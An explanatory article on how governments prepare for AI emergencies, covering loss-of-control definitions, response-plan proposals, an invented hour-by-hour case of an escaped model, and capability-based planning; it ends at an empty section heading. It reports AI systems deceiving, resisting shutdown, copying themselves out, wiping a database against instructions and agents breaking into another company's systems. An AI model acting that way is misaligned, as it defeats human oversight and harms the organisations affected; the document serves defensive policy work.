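# Government emergency preparedness for AI incidents

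## What an AI emergency is and how governments plan for the unlikely

Government emergency preparedness for AI incidents is the work that states do in advance so that they can act quickly when an AI system causes severe harm or is about to. It includes writing response plans, passing laws that let officials halt an AI system, rehearsing crises and deciding which public body will take charge. Governments prepare for floods, pandemics and terrorist attacks in the same way, and most of the vocabulary comes from that work. Unlike floods and pandemics, AI catastrophes have no past record from which experts can estimate how often they happen. Governments therefore have to decide how much money to spend, and how much power to give officials, for an event that may never happen.

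### Incidents and emergencies

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes harm, or escapes the limits set for it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, uses the term only for events that involve actual harm, for example to people's health, critical infrastructure or property (*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, 2024). It calls a danger that has not yet led to harm an "AI hazard". It also grades events by severity, from incident to serious incident to disaster.

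An AI emergency is an incident so severe or fast that ordinary regulation and company action cannot handle it and the state must respond at once. One example would be an AI system that shut down hospital networks across a region and kept spreading while its developer looked for a fix. Ordinary institutions can deal with most incidents, such as a chatbot giving one person bad medical advice. The company fixes the fault, a regulator investigates, and perhaps a court awards damages.

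Experts have not agreed on when an AI incident becomes an emergency. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) defines an "AI catastrophe" as an event on the scale of a major natural disaster, with at least dozens of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. That matches the top tier of China's plan for natural disaster relief and the definition of "catastrophic risk" in Senate Bill 53, California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI developers. Such thresholds are useful for classifying events afterwards but less useful during a fast-moving crisis, because a government that waits to count the damage will act late.

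A scale based on warning signs partly avoids that problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* grades evidence by level. At level 2, worrying behaviour occasionally appears in AI systems already in use. At level 3, the same pattern recurs across different deployments. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, measurable harm or evidence that a system is strategically concealing what it does. At level 5, the means of control have broken down and corrective measures do not work. An incident probably becomes an emergency somewhere between levels 4 and 5. The exact point is hard to decide, and companies have not settled it either. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research institute RAND, found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an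 emergency response.

### Loss of control and AI-enabled attack

An AI emergency could begin in two ways. In an AI-enabled attack, people use AI to do deliberate harm, such as carrying out a cyberattack or making a biological weapon. In a loss of control, the danger comes from the AI system itself. Somani and colleagues define loss of control as "situations where human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI" (one that can do many kinds of task), with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. They point to warning signs that researchers have already seen in advanced models, including deception, self-preservation and the ability to copy themselves without human help.

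Governments organise themselves around this distinction. UK Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, a House of Lords committee report, notes that British risk planners have long separated threats, which involve malicious intent, from hazards, which do not. An AI-enabled attack is clearly a threat, with a culprit whom police and intelligence services already know how to look for. Loss of control is harder to classify. It has no human attacker, but unlike a flood, a system that hides its actions or copies itself to other machines may react to the measures that responders take against it.

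Definitions of loss of control also vary a good deal. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, reviewed them in late 2025. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, looked most closely at two that came out of long consultations:

- The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".
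- The International AI Safety Report, which a large international group of experts writes, refers to systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control".

An AI coding system once wiped a company's live database although its user had explicitly told it to change nothing. Under the European wording, this was arguably a loss of control, since the user could not reliably direct the system. Under the International AI Safety Report's wording it was not, because regaining control was easy. RAND's definition does not specify whether control can be regained, but its reference to potentially catastrophic consequences would presumably exclude this case. If a law used the European wording as its trigger for emergency action (the event or evidence that permits or requires it), officials could invoke the law over a software fault. With the International AI Safety Report's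 wording, they might have to wait until there was little they could do.

Stix and colleagues then turned from definitions to scenarios. They collected 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios in them. Only 12 described the outcome in enough detail for the team to estimate an economic cost. The team used that cost to compare the scenarios on severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). From this they proposed three degrees of loss of control:

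- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain. Its upper limit is about $1.4 billion in losses, which is a US government threshold from 2011 for a national-level event, adjusted for inflation.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and of the greatest possible severity, such as human extinction.

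The categories are helpful, though the evidence behind them is thin. The 12 scenarios range from $30 billion to $550 trillion in damage, all far above the limit for a deviation. Four end in human extinction, and the team concedes that extinction may be over-represented because it is the easiest outcome to price. The team also used the same dollar figure for severity and persistence, so its graph cannot show an event that is mild but very hard to stop. The middle category is the one that matters for emergency planners, because a deviation does not need the state and nobody would be left to respond after an extinction.

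### How emergency management works

Emergency managers commonly divide their work into four phases:

1. **Prevention and preparedness** covers what happens beforehand: making the event less likely, and getting staff, equipment and legal powers ready in case it comes anyway.
2. **Monitoring and warning** means watching for signs of trouble and alerting the people who have to act.
3. **Response** means containing the event and protecting the public.
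4. **Recovery** means restoring services, helping victims and working out what went wrong.

For AI, prevention might include testing a model before release, and response might mean cutting off access to a model or isolating the computers it runs on. The phases depend on one another, because a good response plan can fail if the warning comes too late. Somani and colleagues found that detection currently relies on pre-release tests and developers' own monitoring, with little outside checking, and that models may behave differently in tests than in use. They also warn that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

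A response plan sets out who does what in a given kind of emergency, in what order and under which legal powers. It normally names a lead agency, the public body that will direct the response, which in Britain is called the "lead government department". According to the UK government (2025), internal plans for each catastrophic risk divide the work between that department and the Cabinet Office, which coordinates across government. Choosing the lead in advance is especially important for AI, because one event could be a cyber incident, a public health problem and a diplomatic dispute at once. Several bodies might then claim the lead, or each might assume that another had it.

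Plans also need testing, often through a tabletop exercise, in which officials or experts talk through their decisions in an invented crisis without deploying any equipment. The purpose is to find gaps while they are still easy to fix, such as two agencies that each expect the other to call the AI company.

### Planning by likelihood

Governments cannot prepare for everything, so they usually rank risks by probability and impact and prepare first for those that score highest. This is called likelihood-based planning. One example is the United Kingdom's National Security Risk Assessment, an internal government document whose public version is the National Risk Register.

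The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) explains how UK officials assess risks. The department responsible for a risk describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version after highly unlikely variations are discounted. It then estimates the chance of this scenario occurring at least once within a set period. Estimates for accidents and natural events are based on data and modelling, while for attacks analysts weigh the attackers' intent and capability against the target's vulnerability. Officials convert the result into a score from 1 (below 0.2%) to 5 (above 25%). They score impact separately on seven dimensions, including deaths and injuries, economic damage and disruption to essential services, and plot both scores on a grid. In the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), a pandemic from an unknown pathogen has a 5–25%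 likelihood and a catastrophic impact, which makes it one of the most significant of the register's 95 risks.

A risk has to meet certain criteria before it is placed on the grid. A Cabinet Office document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) gives the criteria from an earlier round of the assessment. The event had to have a credible possibility of occurring within two years. This generally meant evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance in the next year or, for attacks, credible evidence that someone had both the intent and the capability. Officials put risks that fell short "under review" and left them out of the assessment.

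The UK government now assesses non-malicious risks over five years and malicious ones, which can change faster, over two. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) still describes an assessment that leaves out emerging risks beyond two years or below the 1-in-100,000 likelihood threshold. The two-year limit is out of date for non-malicious risks, but the paper's broader criticism does not depend on that limit.

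The probability floor is very low, and some forecasts put the chance of an AI catastrophe well above it. The bigger obstacle for AI is probably another rule in the same Cabinet Office document, under which officials could exclude a risk because there was "not enough evidence to be able to assess it". This rule treats a risk that nobody can estimate like one known to be tiny. Sam Hilton made a similar point to the Lords committee in *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, arguing that Britain was likely to be poorly prepared for risks whose likelihood is hard to estimate, because the national assessment does not capture them well.

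AI fits that description. Mengesha and colleagues note that experts' timelines for AI differ by orders of magnitude, that new abilities can emerge abruptly and that systems fail in unpredictable ways. Official studies have not narrowed the range much. A 2023 UK government paper found too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future AI, though it reported that many experts thought one highly unlikely. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) still calls AI's course "highly uncertain".

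The British register classifies AI as a chronic risk, a long-term challenge like climate change, rather than an acute risk, a sudden event that calls for an emergency response. The government assesses chronic risks by a separate method. When a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios, the minister, Jarvis, pointed to the chronic classification and to a separate AI risk register in the science ministry (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Departments still have to show how AI worsens acute risks such as cyberattacks, and the government also prepares for consequences that many emergencies share, such as the loss of essential services, whatever the cause. Those preparations would help people cope with an AI emergency, but they would not help anyone stop the AI system.

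### Planning by possibility

The main alternative, possibilistic planning, comes from the sociology of disasters. It means preparing for what could happen and would be disastrous, without first estimating how likely it is. The term owes much to the American sociologist Lee Clarke, who objects in *Worst Cases* (2005) to the common view that worrying about improbable events is irrational, and argues for putting consequences ahead of probabilities. A reviewer of the book gave the example of a nuclear plant, where a probabilist asks how likely a meltdown is and a possibilist asks what happens if the plant "has a really bad day".

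Clarke argues that people already reason this way. In the University of Chicago Press' *An Interview with Lee Clarke*, he gives the example of air passengers, who know that a crash is extremely unlikely but also know what will happen if the plane gets into serious trouble at thirty thousand feet. He thinks it reasonable to worry about both. Similarly, someone who buys life insurance will probably not die today, yet most people would call it irresponsible to go without. Clarke's statistical argument in *Possibilistic Thinking* (2008) applies especially to AI. He says large disasters are so rare that they do not form a meaningful distribution, which leaves little basis for estimating their probability.

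Planners who ignore likelihood have no way to choose among the many disasters they can imagine. Clarke says that likelihood still counts, and wants possibilistic thinking to balance probabilistic thinking. This is sensible for plane crashes, where the probability is known and a planner can weigh it against the consequences. It is less clear what to do when nobody can state the probability, and Clarke's examples do not settle that.

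Worst-case thinking also does not have to lead to a more powerful central government. Clarke, speaking after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, said that command and control does not work in disasters and that resources should go to the local people who will be there when something goes wrong. Katrina is also a warning that predicting a disaster does not ensure readiness, since in Clarke's account it was "predictable and predicted" and officials were still not ready.

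People who take AI emergencies seriously hold four main positions on what governments should prepare. Some, including the RAND team, want plans written in advance for specific dangers such as loss of control. Mengesha and colleagues want governments to build general capabilities that are useful in many crises, because the crisis that arrives is unlikely to match a specific plan. Others prioritize a legal power to order AI systems to shut down, since a plan is of little use if nobody has the authority to carry it out. A fourth group considers the emergency powers themselves a danger and wants firm legal limits on them before a crisis gives officials a reason to use them.

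## The case for AI-specific response plans

Advocates of AI-specific response plans argue that current AI policy concentrates on prevention and neglects what happens when prevention fails. According to *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, neither the EU's AI Act nor the main American and international frameworks give governments a coherent way to coordinate when an incident crosses borders or hits several sectors at once. The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, says governments have playbooks for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and established channels for nuclear threats, but almost nothing equivalent for AI. California, New York and the EU now require companies to report AI incidents, but the organisation warns that "reporting is not response". Officials who receive a report may not know who is in charge or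 what to do next.

### Plans built from scenarios

Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) made an early version of the argument in *AI Emergency Preparedness*. They asked whether the US federal government would notice an AI emergency in time and know how to handle it. For each of several threats, they invented a plausible emergency, worked out how officials could detect it and respond, and listed what was missing. They did not estimate how likely the emergencies were. In their view, a plausible threat to national security deserves preparation even while experts disagree about it. This is effectively possibilistic planning, though they did not call it that.

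They developed three scenarios in detail:

1. A company uses its own AI system to speed up AI research. Its leaders refuse to slow down because they fear a rival, and the system slips out of their control.
2. A foreign state steals the weights of a powerful model from a US company and runs it without proper safeguards.
3. A company publishes a model's weights. Within months, people find a cheap way around its safeguards, which makes biological weapons easier to develop.

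Wasil and colleagues then looked for points where the government would fail. The first was detection. Employees are often the first to see that a new model is dangerous, but in the first scenario the worried employees do not know whom to contact. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report the results of safety tests, but not dangerous abilities that a researcher noticed outside a formal test. The second was escalation to someone senior enough to act. A junior official might not know where to send the information, and a senior one might not see why a model that is good at AI research is a security problem. Finally, officials who understood the danger would have had little time to think about what to do.

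Most of the remedies come from other fields. Wasil and colleagues want regular interviews with staff at AI companies and a hotline whose operators can recognise an AI emergency. They also want government auditors inside the companies, like the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants, and an office for AI emergencies modelled on the White House's pandemic office. The response plans would be short and practical, with flowcharts, instructions for the first hours and contact details for people at AI companies, cloud companies and security agencies. One model is the US Department of Transportation's emergency response guidebook. In the first scenario, the plan for the first 48 hours is to halt development of the system, secure its weights and bring AI and national security experts together. Regular drills would test whether these measures work.

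The proposal includes a response for only the first of its three scenarios, a large gap that the team acknowledges. For stolen or published weights, the team discusses prevention instead, because nobody can recall weights once they have spread. A response plan therefore has least to offer in those two emergencies. The team's claim that governments can invest in preparedness "without affecting innovation" is also overstated. It may be true of hotlines and drills, but the paper also suggests restricting the publication of some weights and moving some research into secure national laboratories, and both would affect companies a great deal.

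### Plans for loss of control

RAND's July 2025 study, by Somani and colleagues, covers only loss of control but gives more detail on who should do what. They worry most that governments and companies have no common framework. Experts disagree about which abilities could lead to a loss of control, how safeguards would interact with those abilities, and which warning signs are most useful. Ordinary cybersecurity tools such as firewalls and malware detection remain essential, but the researchers doubt they would be enough. Open-weight models are a particular problem because people can modify and run them with little oversight.

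The study's main recommendations divide the work roughly like this:

| Stage | Governments | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Agree with developers on what counts as a loss of control and how to recognise one; share information and track computing resources | Develop standard tests and make them more reliable |
| Escalation | Consider compulsory reporting of incidents; protect employees who raise concerns | Write clear procedures for raising the alarm and rehearse them |
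| Containment | Strengthen security around model weights and algorithms | Prepare fast, flexible containment measures and research better ones |

The rows build on each other. For example, a company cannot write a sensible rule for when to call the government until both agree on what they are looking for. This is probably why the team puts a shared definition at the top of its list, although a definition sounds less urgent than a way to stop a system.

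In October 2025, RAND researchers Boudreaux, Vermeer, Horton and Kalra published *The Case for AI Loss of Control Response Planning*. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, summarises it as an argument that planning is urgent, with a first outline focused on the institutions and governance a response would need. Boudreaux also worked on a RAND crisis exercise, described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), whose participants wanted a detailed plan before the crisis hit. Their two other priorities were rapid analysis of AI and cyber events and tougher critical infrastructure, which would be useful with or without an AI plan.

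### Planning for prevention to fail

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, applied the argument to Britain in September 2025 in *Preparing for AI security incidents*. The author, Tommy Shaffer Shane, made 34 proposals for an AI bill that the British government had long delayed. Gevao, in the law firm Burges Salmon's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, explains that they follow Britain's approach to biological security and have four objectives:

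- **Anticipation:** the government gets information from companies about threats from frontier models, so that it can assess risks and plan for scenarios.
- **Prevention:** government and business manage the threats they already know about.
- **Preparation:** the whole of society, including leading AI companies, regularly tests its readiness.
- **Response:** the government has strong legal powers to direct companies during an incident.

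The centre found Britain weakest on the last objective. It wants ministers to have emergency powers to obtain information from AI companies, direct what they do and, if necessary, restrict access to their models. Shane told TIME that laws from 20 or 50 years ago were not written for this technology. In a crisis, ministers might need action within hours but could find that the levers they pull are "not really attached to anything".

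Shane is also more pessimistic about prevention than Wasil and colleagues, who want to stop dangerous weights from spreading. He assumes that strict rules on models will not come and that dangerous models will be more widely used than anyone would like. This makes his proposals easier for a government that wants AI investment to accept, but Britain would have to rely on its response more often. For some emergencies, such as a pandemic that began with a published model, cutting off access would come too late.

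### Sorting emergencies by the response they need

Because nobody can write a plan for every AI emergency, Gruetzemacher proposes sorting emergencies by what responders would have to do. He begins with the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which defines loss of control as a situation in which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible".

If regaining control is impossible, a response plan is useless, and only work done beforehand can help. Gruetzemacher calls this resilience. For example, engineers could give power stations a physical shutdown mechanism that people control and that no cyberattack can bypass. An escaped system could still do a great deal of damage, but it could not stop people from cutting the power. The aim is to make regaining control possible, even if it is extremely costly.

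The extremely costly cases do need plans, and the kind of plan depends on whether the AI system is working against the responders. An accidental loss of control involves no such resistance. For example, several AI systems might react to one another faster than people can follow and use up energy or money before anyone can step in. For these cases, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, like the automatic halt in share trading when prices fall too fast. They trigger without waiting for permission, and normal operation resumes after people investigate. When the system resists, in an adversarial loss of control, officials take increasingly severe measures, with more senior approval at each step, and keep each measure in place until they are confident it has worked.

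He also grades measures by how much they disrupt. Class 0 measures affect a single data centre at most. Class 1 measures restrict critical infrastructure, for example by shutting down whole cloud regions or parts of the network. Class 2 measures shut down infrastructure, including electricity, on a large scale and could harm billions of people by disrupting food, water and medical care. He says officials should use a class of measures only when the damage from the incident is about as great as the damage the measures would do. He therefore also wants governments to strengthen food, medicine and power supplies, because leaders who know the country can survive a shutdown are more likely to order one when they need it.

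After containing an AI system, officials still have to remove it, because reconnecting the computers first would undo the containment. Gruetzemacher makes "threat neutralization" a separate step between containment and recovery. An adversarial system may also have left dormant copies elsewhere that are hard to find.

The framework is the most developed of these proposals, but it depends on officials knowing early whether they face an accident or an adversary. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of scope. He says class 2 measures need very high confidence that the threat is real, then concedes in a footnote that such confidence may not come quickly. Officials would therefore have less time to check this decision than any other in the plan, though it is the most drastic.

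### An emergency hour by hour

An invented case shows how these proposals would fit together. A US company has trained a model but not released it. One evening a cloud provider, which rents out computers over the internet, finds an unfamiliar AI model running on its machines under an account it cannot trace to a real customer.

At hour 0 of the invented case, only the provider knows. This is plausible, because developers mainly watch their own computers. In a real case reported in the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again*, OpenAI agents undergoing an evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They took more than 17,000 actions before Hugging Face contained them, and OpenAI did not realise for several days that its agents were responsible. In the invented case, the provider's staff cannot tell whose model they have found, because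 nobody outside the developer has seen it. If they have the contact list that Wasil and colleagues recommend, they can phone the leading developers that night. Otherwise they will probably write to a few general security addresses and wait.

By hour 3, one developer has compared the files with its own and recognised its unreleased model. Nobody yet knows whether an employee or a hacker stole the weights or the model got past the company's monitoring and copied itself out. Either way, the developer should stop using the model and secure the remaining copies in case another gets out.

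At hour 4, the developer calls the government. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes requiring developers to notify a government agency of such incidents. The first version of the proposal allowed them at most 24 hours, which would be a long time in this case. The developer also needs to reach someone who understands what it is reporting. A night-shift official who has never heard of model weights could easily log the call as ordinary cloud fraud and not pass it on until morning.

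One agency has to take charge by hour 6. If a person stole the weights, the FBI is the natural choice. If the model escaped on its own, there is no obvious criminal to pursue, and the government's cybersecurity agency or its AI specialists might expect to lead. A good plan would name one agency to lead in either case and let it hand over later. Otherwise, officials could spend the first day arguing about the cause. The lead agency would then call in AI and security experts, as Wasil and colleagues advise.

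At hour 8, the agency asks the provider to cut the model off. The provider can probably do this under its contract with the customer, so the agency doesn't need a new law yet. The timing is harder, because an immediate shutdown could destroy evidence of where other copies are, while a delay gives the thief or the model time to make more. Gruetzemacher describes a brief "self-exfiltration window" in which a capable system has escaped but not yet built up backups. If the model escaped by itself, speed matters more than complete evidence. The plan could tell the provider to save an exact offline copy of the machines' contents, then switch the machines off.

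Between hours 12 and 24, investigators find signs of a second copy at another cloud company and possibly a third abroad. Voluntary cooperation may run out at this point. Officials now want every large cloud provider to search its machines, the developer to hand over the technical details needed for the search, and any unwilling company to shut the model down. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience wants British ministers to have much the same powers. In the United States, officials would have to rely on search warrants, older laws and goodwill. As of 23 November 2026, none of the three current proposals for emergency shutdown powers, from California and Congress, had become law, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*. An American law would not resolve the problem of a copy abroad. Vermeer, who studied ways of countering a rogue AI for RAND, concluded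 that unilateral action at short notice would be risky and probably insufficient, and that countries should ideally coordinate before a crisis.

The public has to hear about the incident between hours 24 and 48. Dozens of companies and several governments are searching for copies by then, so a leak is likely. An early announcement might warn a thief, but a late one would damage the trust that officials need if things get worse. A reasonable rule would be to tell people as soon as officials restrict a service that the public uses or can offer advice that would protect people, and within 48 hours in any case. The announcement should come from the government because AI companies have their own reputations to think about. In October 2026, Curi reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that the companies were already preparing for public anger after a disaster.

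From the third day, the work slows. Investigators check that no copies of the model remain before the cloud companies lift their restrictions, and the developer has to explain how it got out before being allowed to resume work.

The plan saves time in this story mainly because people do not have to find each other or argue about who is in charge, and it does much less to speed up the technical work. The story assumes the provider noticed the model on the first evening. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that methods for detecting a loss of control have not kept pace with AI's abilities, even though companies moved quickly to lock down their systems after agents escaped from evaluations in the summer of 2026. If the provider had noticed three weeks later, the copies might have been in dozens of places, and the first day of the plan would have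 been of little use.

### Plans that do not fit the crisis

Critics of this approach think that a real crisis will rarely match the one in the plan. After a simulated AI crisis, one participant, Peter Huang, said that there was no plan or manual for any of the contingencies and that it "seems impossible" to write one that would cover them all (the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown*). Wasil and colleagues themselves say that "reality will always fail to conform perfectly to a scenario". The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face supports the critics. Agents left an evaluation and entered another company's systems without doing serious harm, and none of the three 2024 scenarios closely resembles that incident. Political leaders have the same problem with plans of every kind. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, recall how the September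 11 attacks, the Arab uprisings and Russia's invasion of Ukraine each upset an American president's plans.

Planners reply that a response plan is not a script. RAND's *Planning for Significant Cyber Incidents* (Kotila, Hodgson and colleagues) describes a process in which planners survey the threats, set objectives, develop several courses of action, draft the plan and look for what could go wrong with it. They then exercise the plan, review the lessons and keep it up to date. RAND's *Managing Response to Significant Cyber Incidents* (Hodgson, Clark-Ginsberg and colleagues, 2022) suggests that companies and officials agree in advance on what information would show that a serious incident has happened and how they would decide to activate the plan. Such an agreement is useful even if nobody predicted the particular attack. For example, if OpenAI and Hugging Face had already agreed on a way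 to trace unknown agents, OpenAI might have learned within hours that the agents were its own.

Gruetzemacher's sorting also answers part of the objection. Stix and colleagues found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, and a separate plan for each would be unmanageable. A government that groups the scenarios by the response they need can prepare a few kinds of response and choose among them in an emergency, if it can tell which kind of emergency it faces.

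The planners' reply is convincing for the organisational side of a response, since contact lists, a lead agency and rehearsed decisions would help in almost any AI emergency. It is weaker for containment, because what works depends on where the system is running and what it can do. The reply also partly supports the critics' case, because the parts of a plan that remain useful if planners guess the scenario wrong are the least tied to any scenario. That is close to the argument for building general capabilities. Even so, some of the preparation has to be about AI. Hotline staff need to know what model weights are, and investigators need a way to recognise an unreleased model.

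Planners have less to say about slow losses of control. Boudreaux worries about people handing over decisions to AI a little at a time, and says in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) that "there might not be some clear, dramatic moment" when they lose their ability to choose. Gruetzemacher includes a similar case, "slow capture", among accidental losses of control. A gradual loss may involve neither the sudden change that trips a circuit breaker nor the clear starting time that an hour-by-hour plan needs, so regulators would have to deal with it well before anyone called it an emergency.

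## The case for general response capabilities

Some planners want a government to build the abilities it would need in almost any AI emergency before it writes plans for particular ones. Mengesha and colleagues published the most detailed version of this argument for AI in August 2026. They doubt that a real crisis will match a specific plan, and they think a government can work out what it would need to do more easily than it can predict what will happen. For example, officials can work out which agency would respond if an unreleased model copied itself to rented computers, and which legal powers they would lack, without knowing how likely that is.

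### Planning for many futures

The case for general response capabilities comes from a branch of policy research called decision making under deep uncertainty. According to RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, uncertainty is "deep" when experts do not know or cannot agree on how a system works, what the probabilities are or how to value the possible outcomes. Planners usually choose the policy that does best in their best estimate of the future. Researchers in this field instead test each policy against a wide range of plausible futures and look for a "robust" one, meaning one that does acceptably in most of them. On one reading, which i2Insights' *Managing deep uncertainty* links to the "no regrets" approach, a plan is robust if it leaves little cause for regret however things turn out. A torch, for instance, helps in a flood, a blackout or a snowstorm, while a pump is far better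 in a flood but useless in a blackout.

Military planners took up a similar approach. *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation* (Davis, 2002) set out how the US Defense Department could adopt it. Davis defined capabilities-based planning as building abilities that would be useful in many situations, given an uncertain future and a limited budget. The budget matters because almost any capability would be useful in some future, and a government cannot buy them all. Planners can still consider particular enemies. According to the National Academies' *Naval Analytical Capabilities* (2005), the department's earlier analysis went wrong mainly because it relied on single scenarios, and much less because it considered threats.

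### Fifteen scenarios and 36 capabilities

The United States tried the approach on domestic emergencies after the September 11 attacks. In December 2003 President Bush told the new Department of Homeland Security to set a national goal for preparedness against all kinds of disaster. The department worked from 15 scenarios that the White House's Homeland Security Council had developed. Twelve were terrorist attacks, and the others were an earthquake, a hurricane and an influenza pandemic. Bea (2005) explains in *The National Preparedness System* that the scenarios were meant to show the full range of needs, not to represent likely events. Officials listed more than 1,600 tasks that the scenarios would involve, picked out about 300 critical ones and grouped these into the 36 capabilities of the Target Capabilities List, such as search and rescue.

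The emphasis on terrorism did less damage than one might expect. *Homeland Security* (2005), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that 30 of the 36 capabilities applied to every kind of hazard. The department's analysis showed that about 80% of the tasks recurred whatever the scenario. One expert told the auditors that managing the Pentagon site on September 11 had combined five routines: a plane crash, a building fire, a collapsed structure, a crime scene and crowd control. Firefighters and police already knew all five before the focus on terrorism.

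This is good evidence that capabilities carry over from one crisis to another, although the auditors compared written definitions and could not observe how well responders performed. Listing a capability also does not ensure that responders have it. A major hurricane was one of the 15 scenarios, and Hurricane Katrina struck weeks after the audit. The department did not expect to finish its system for checking whether responders had the listed capabilities until 2008.

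GAO's main worry was that it could not see how the department would decide which gaps to fill first, because officials had deliberately considered consequences but not probability. They had left out probability because terrorism was so uncertain. Bea reports a related fear that the national concern with terrorism would push aside local priorities, particularly natural disasters. Mengesha and colleagues complain that a fixed set of scenarios from the mid-2000s kept shaping the list long after the threats had changed. They still describe the list as a possible place for AI planning in the United States, but the government has replaced it with a set of "core capabilities", as the *Crosswalk of Target Capabilities to Core Capabilities* records.

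### Britain's influenza plan

Mengesha and colleagues' main example of a failed bet is Britain, where an influenza pandemic topped the risk register from 2008 to 2020. Hallett's *Module 1 report* (2024), the first from the COVID-19 inquiry she chairs, concluded that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic".

The government's 2019 risk assessment shows how this happened. In one scenario, an influenza pandemic infected half the population and killed 820,000 people. In another, a new disease modelled on the SARS outbreak of 2002–03 caused 2,000 casualties and 200 deaths. Planners assumed that influenza would spread largely unchecked and that basic contact tracing would control the smaller outbreak. COVID-19 reached the scale of the influenza scenario but called for contact tracing as a first step, and planners had no reason under either scenario to build a tracing system that could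 grow to that size.

Hallett wants British governments to assess a wider range of scenarios and give less weight to likelihood. She also wants officials to start their assessments from what the country can already do, because a new disease is a smaller risk to a country that can test and trace at scale.

However, the episode only partly supports capability planning, because British officials thought they were already doing it. Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office's emergency planning secretariat from 2016 to 2020, told the inquiry that nobody could reasonably plan for everything. She said the system used risk assessment to identify capabilities, which officials would adapt quickly to events, and that her office did not have the capacity to work through multiple pandemic scenarios. Officials derived their capabilities from two narrow scenarios, so the capabilities were narrow too.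 A government that wants general capabilities still has to think about scenarios, and probably about more of them than a government that writes a few specific plans.

### From AI scenarios to a list of capabilities

Mengesha and colleagues try to do this for AI in a way that makes their choices visible. Their method has four steps:

1. They choose four classes of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, biological harm involving AI and cyber harm involving AI.
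2. They vary the scenarios within each class along three axes, each with two settings. For cyber harm, the axes are whether somebody intends the outcome, whether access to the AI capability is concentrated or widespread, and whether the AI takes the decisive action itself or needs a person's approval. This gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. The team looks for a published scenario to fit each one and prefers the more severe if several fit.
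3. They list 65 response capabilities, each an action on a target, such as "contain a deployed model".
4. They rate each capability in each scenario, writing down their reasons before giving a score.

Raters first answer three yes/no questions, which the team calls gates: whether the capability is applicable (it meets a need in this scenario), deployable (a competent government could improvise it in time), and necessary (the response would fail without it). They then rate its effectiveness and side effects on three-point scales. Effectiveness ranges from negligible to a major change in the course of the crisis. Side effects, which the team calls externalities, range from money and staff time to severe harm, such as harm that lasts for years after the measure ends.

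These ratings all depend on timing, because cutting off a model on the first day is very different from cutting it off in the third week. The team therefore rates each capability as of the earliest moment when it is needed, a well-meaning government would know to act, and the action could still reach its target.

The ratings form a grid of capabilities against scenarios, and officials can apply whatever decision rule suits their priorities. The one the team discusses most is the "no-regret" rule. Write A for applicable (1 for yes, 0 for no), E for effectiveness and X for side effects, with E and X each scored from 1 to 3. The no-regret count for a capability *c* is the number of scenarios *s* that pass three tests:

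R(*c*) = |{ *s* : A(*c*,*s*) = 1, E(*c*,*s*) ≥ 2, X(*c*,*s*) ≤ 2 }|

In words, the capability has to meet a need, do at least some good and avoid severe side effects. The example below compares two capabilities over four scenarios. **All the scenarios and ratings in it are invented.**

| Invented scenario | Convene the responsible agencies (A, E, X) | Counts? | Contain a deployed model (A, E, X) | Counts? |
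|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model copies itself across several cloud companies | 1, 2, 1 | Yes | 1, 3, 2 | Yes |
| A pathogen that someone designed with AI is already spreading | 1, 2, 1 | Yes | 0 | No |
| AI agents attack hospitals through a service the hospitals depend on | 1, 2, 1 | Yes | 1, 3, 3 | No |
| Automated trading systems crash a market within minutes | 1, 1, 1 | No | 1, 2, 2 | Yes |

Convening the agencies works in three of the four cases. It fails only in the market crash, which is over before they can meet. Containing the model works in two. It does nothing about a pathogen that is already spreading, and in the hospital case the shutdown would do severe harm.

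The ranking depends on the rule and on which scenarios are in the library. If officials count only scenarios in which a capability changes the course of the crisis (E = 3) without severe side effects, containment scores 1 and convening scores 0. Adding two more market crashes with the same ratings would put containment ahead under the no-regret rule, by 4 to 3. Mengesha and colleagues refuse to weight scenarios by likelihood because that would bring back the predictions they want to avoid. They acknowledge that the choice of scenarios then becomes a form of weighting.

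### What the pilot found

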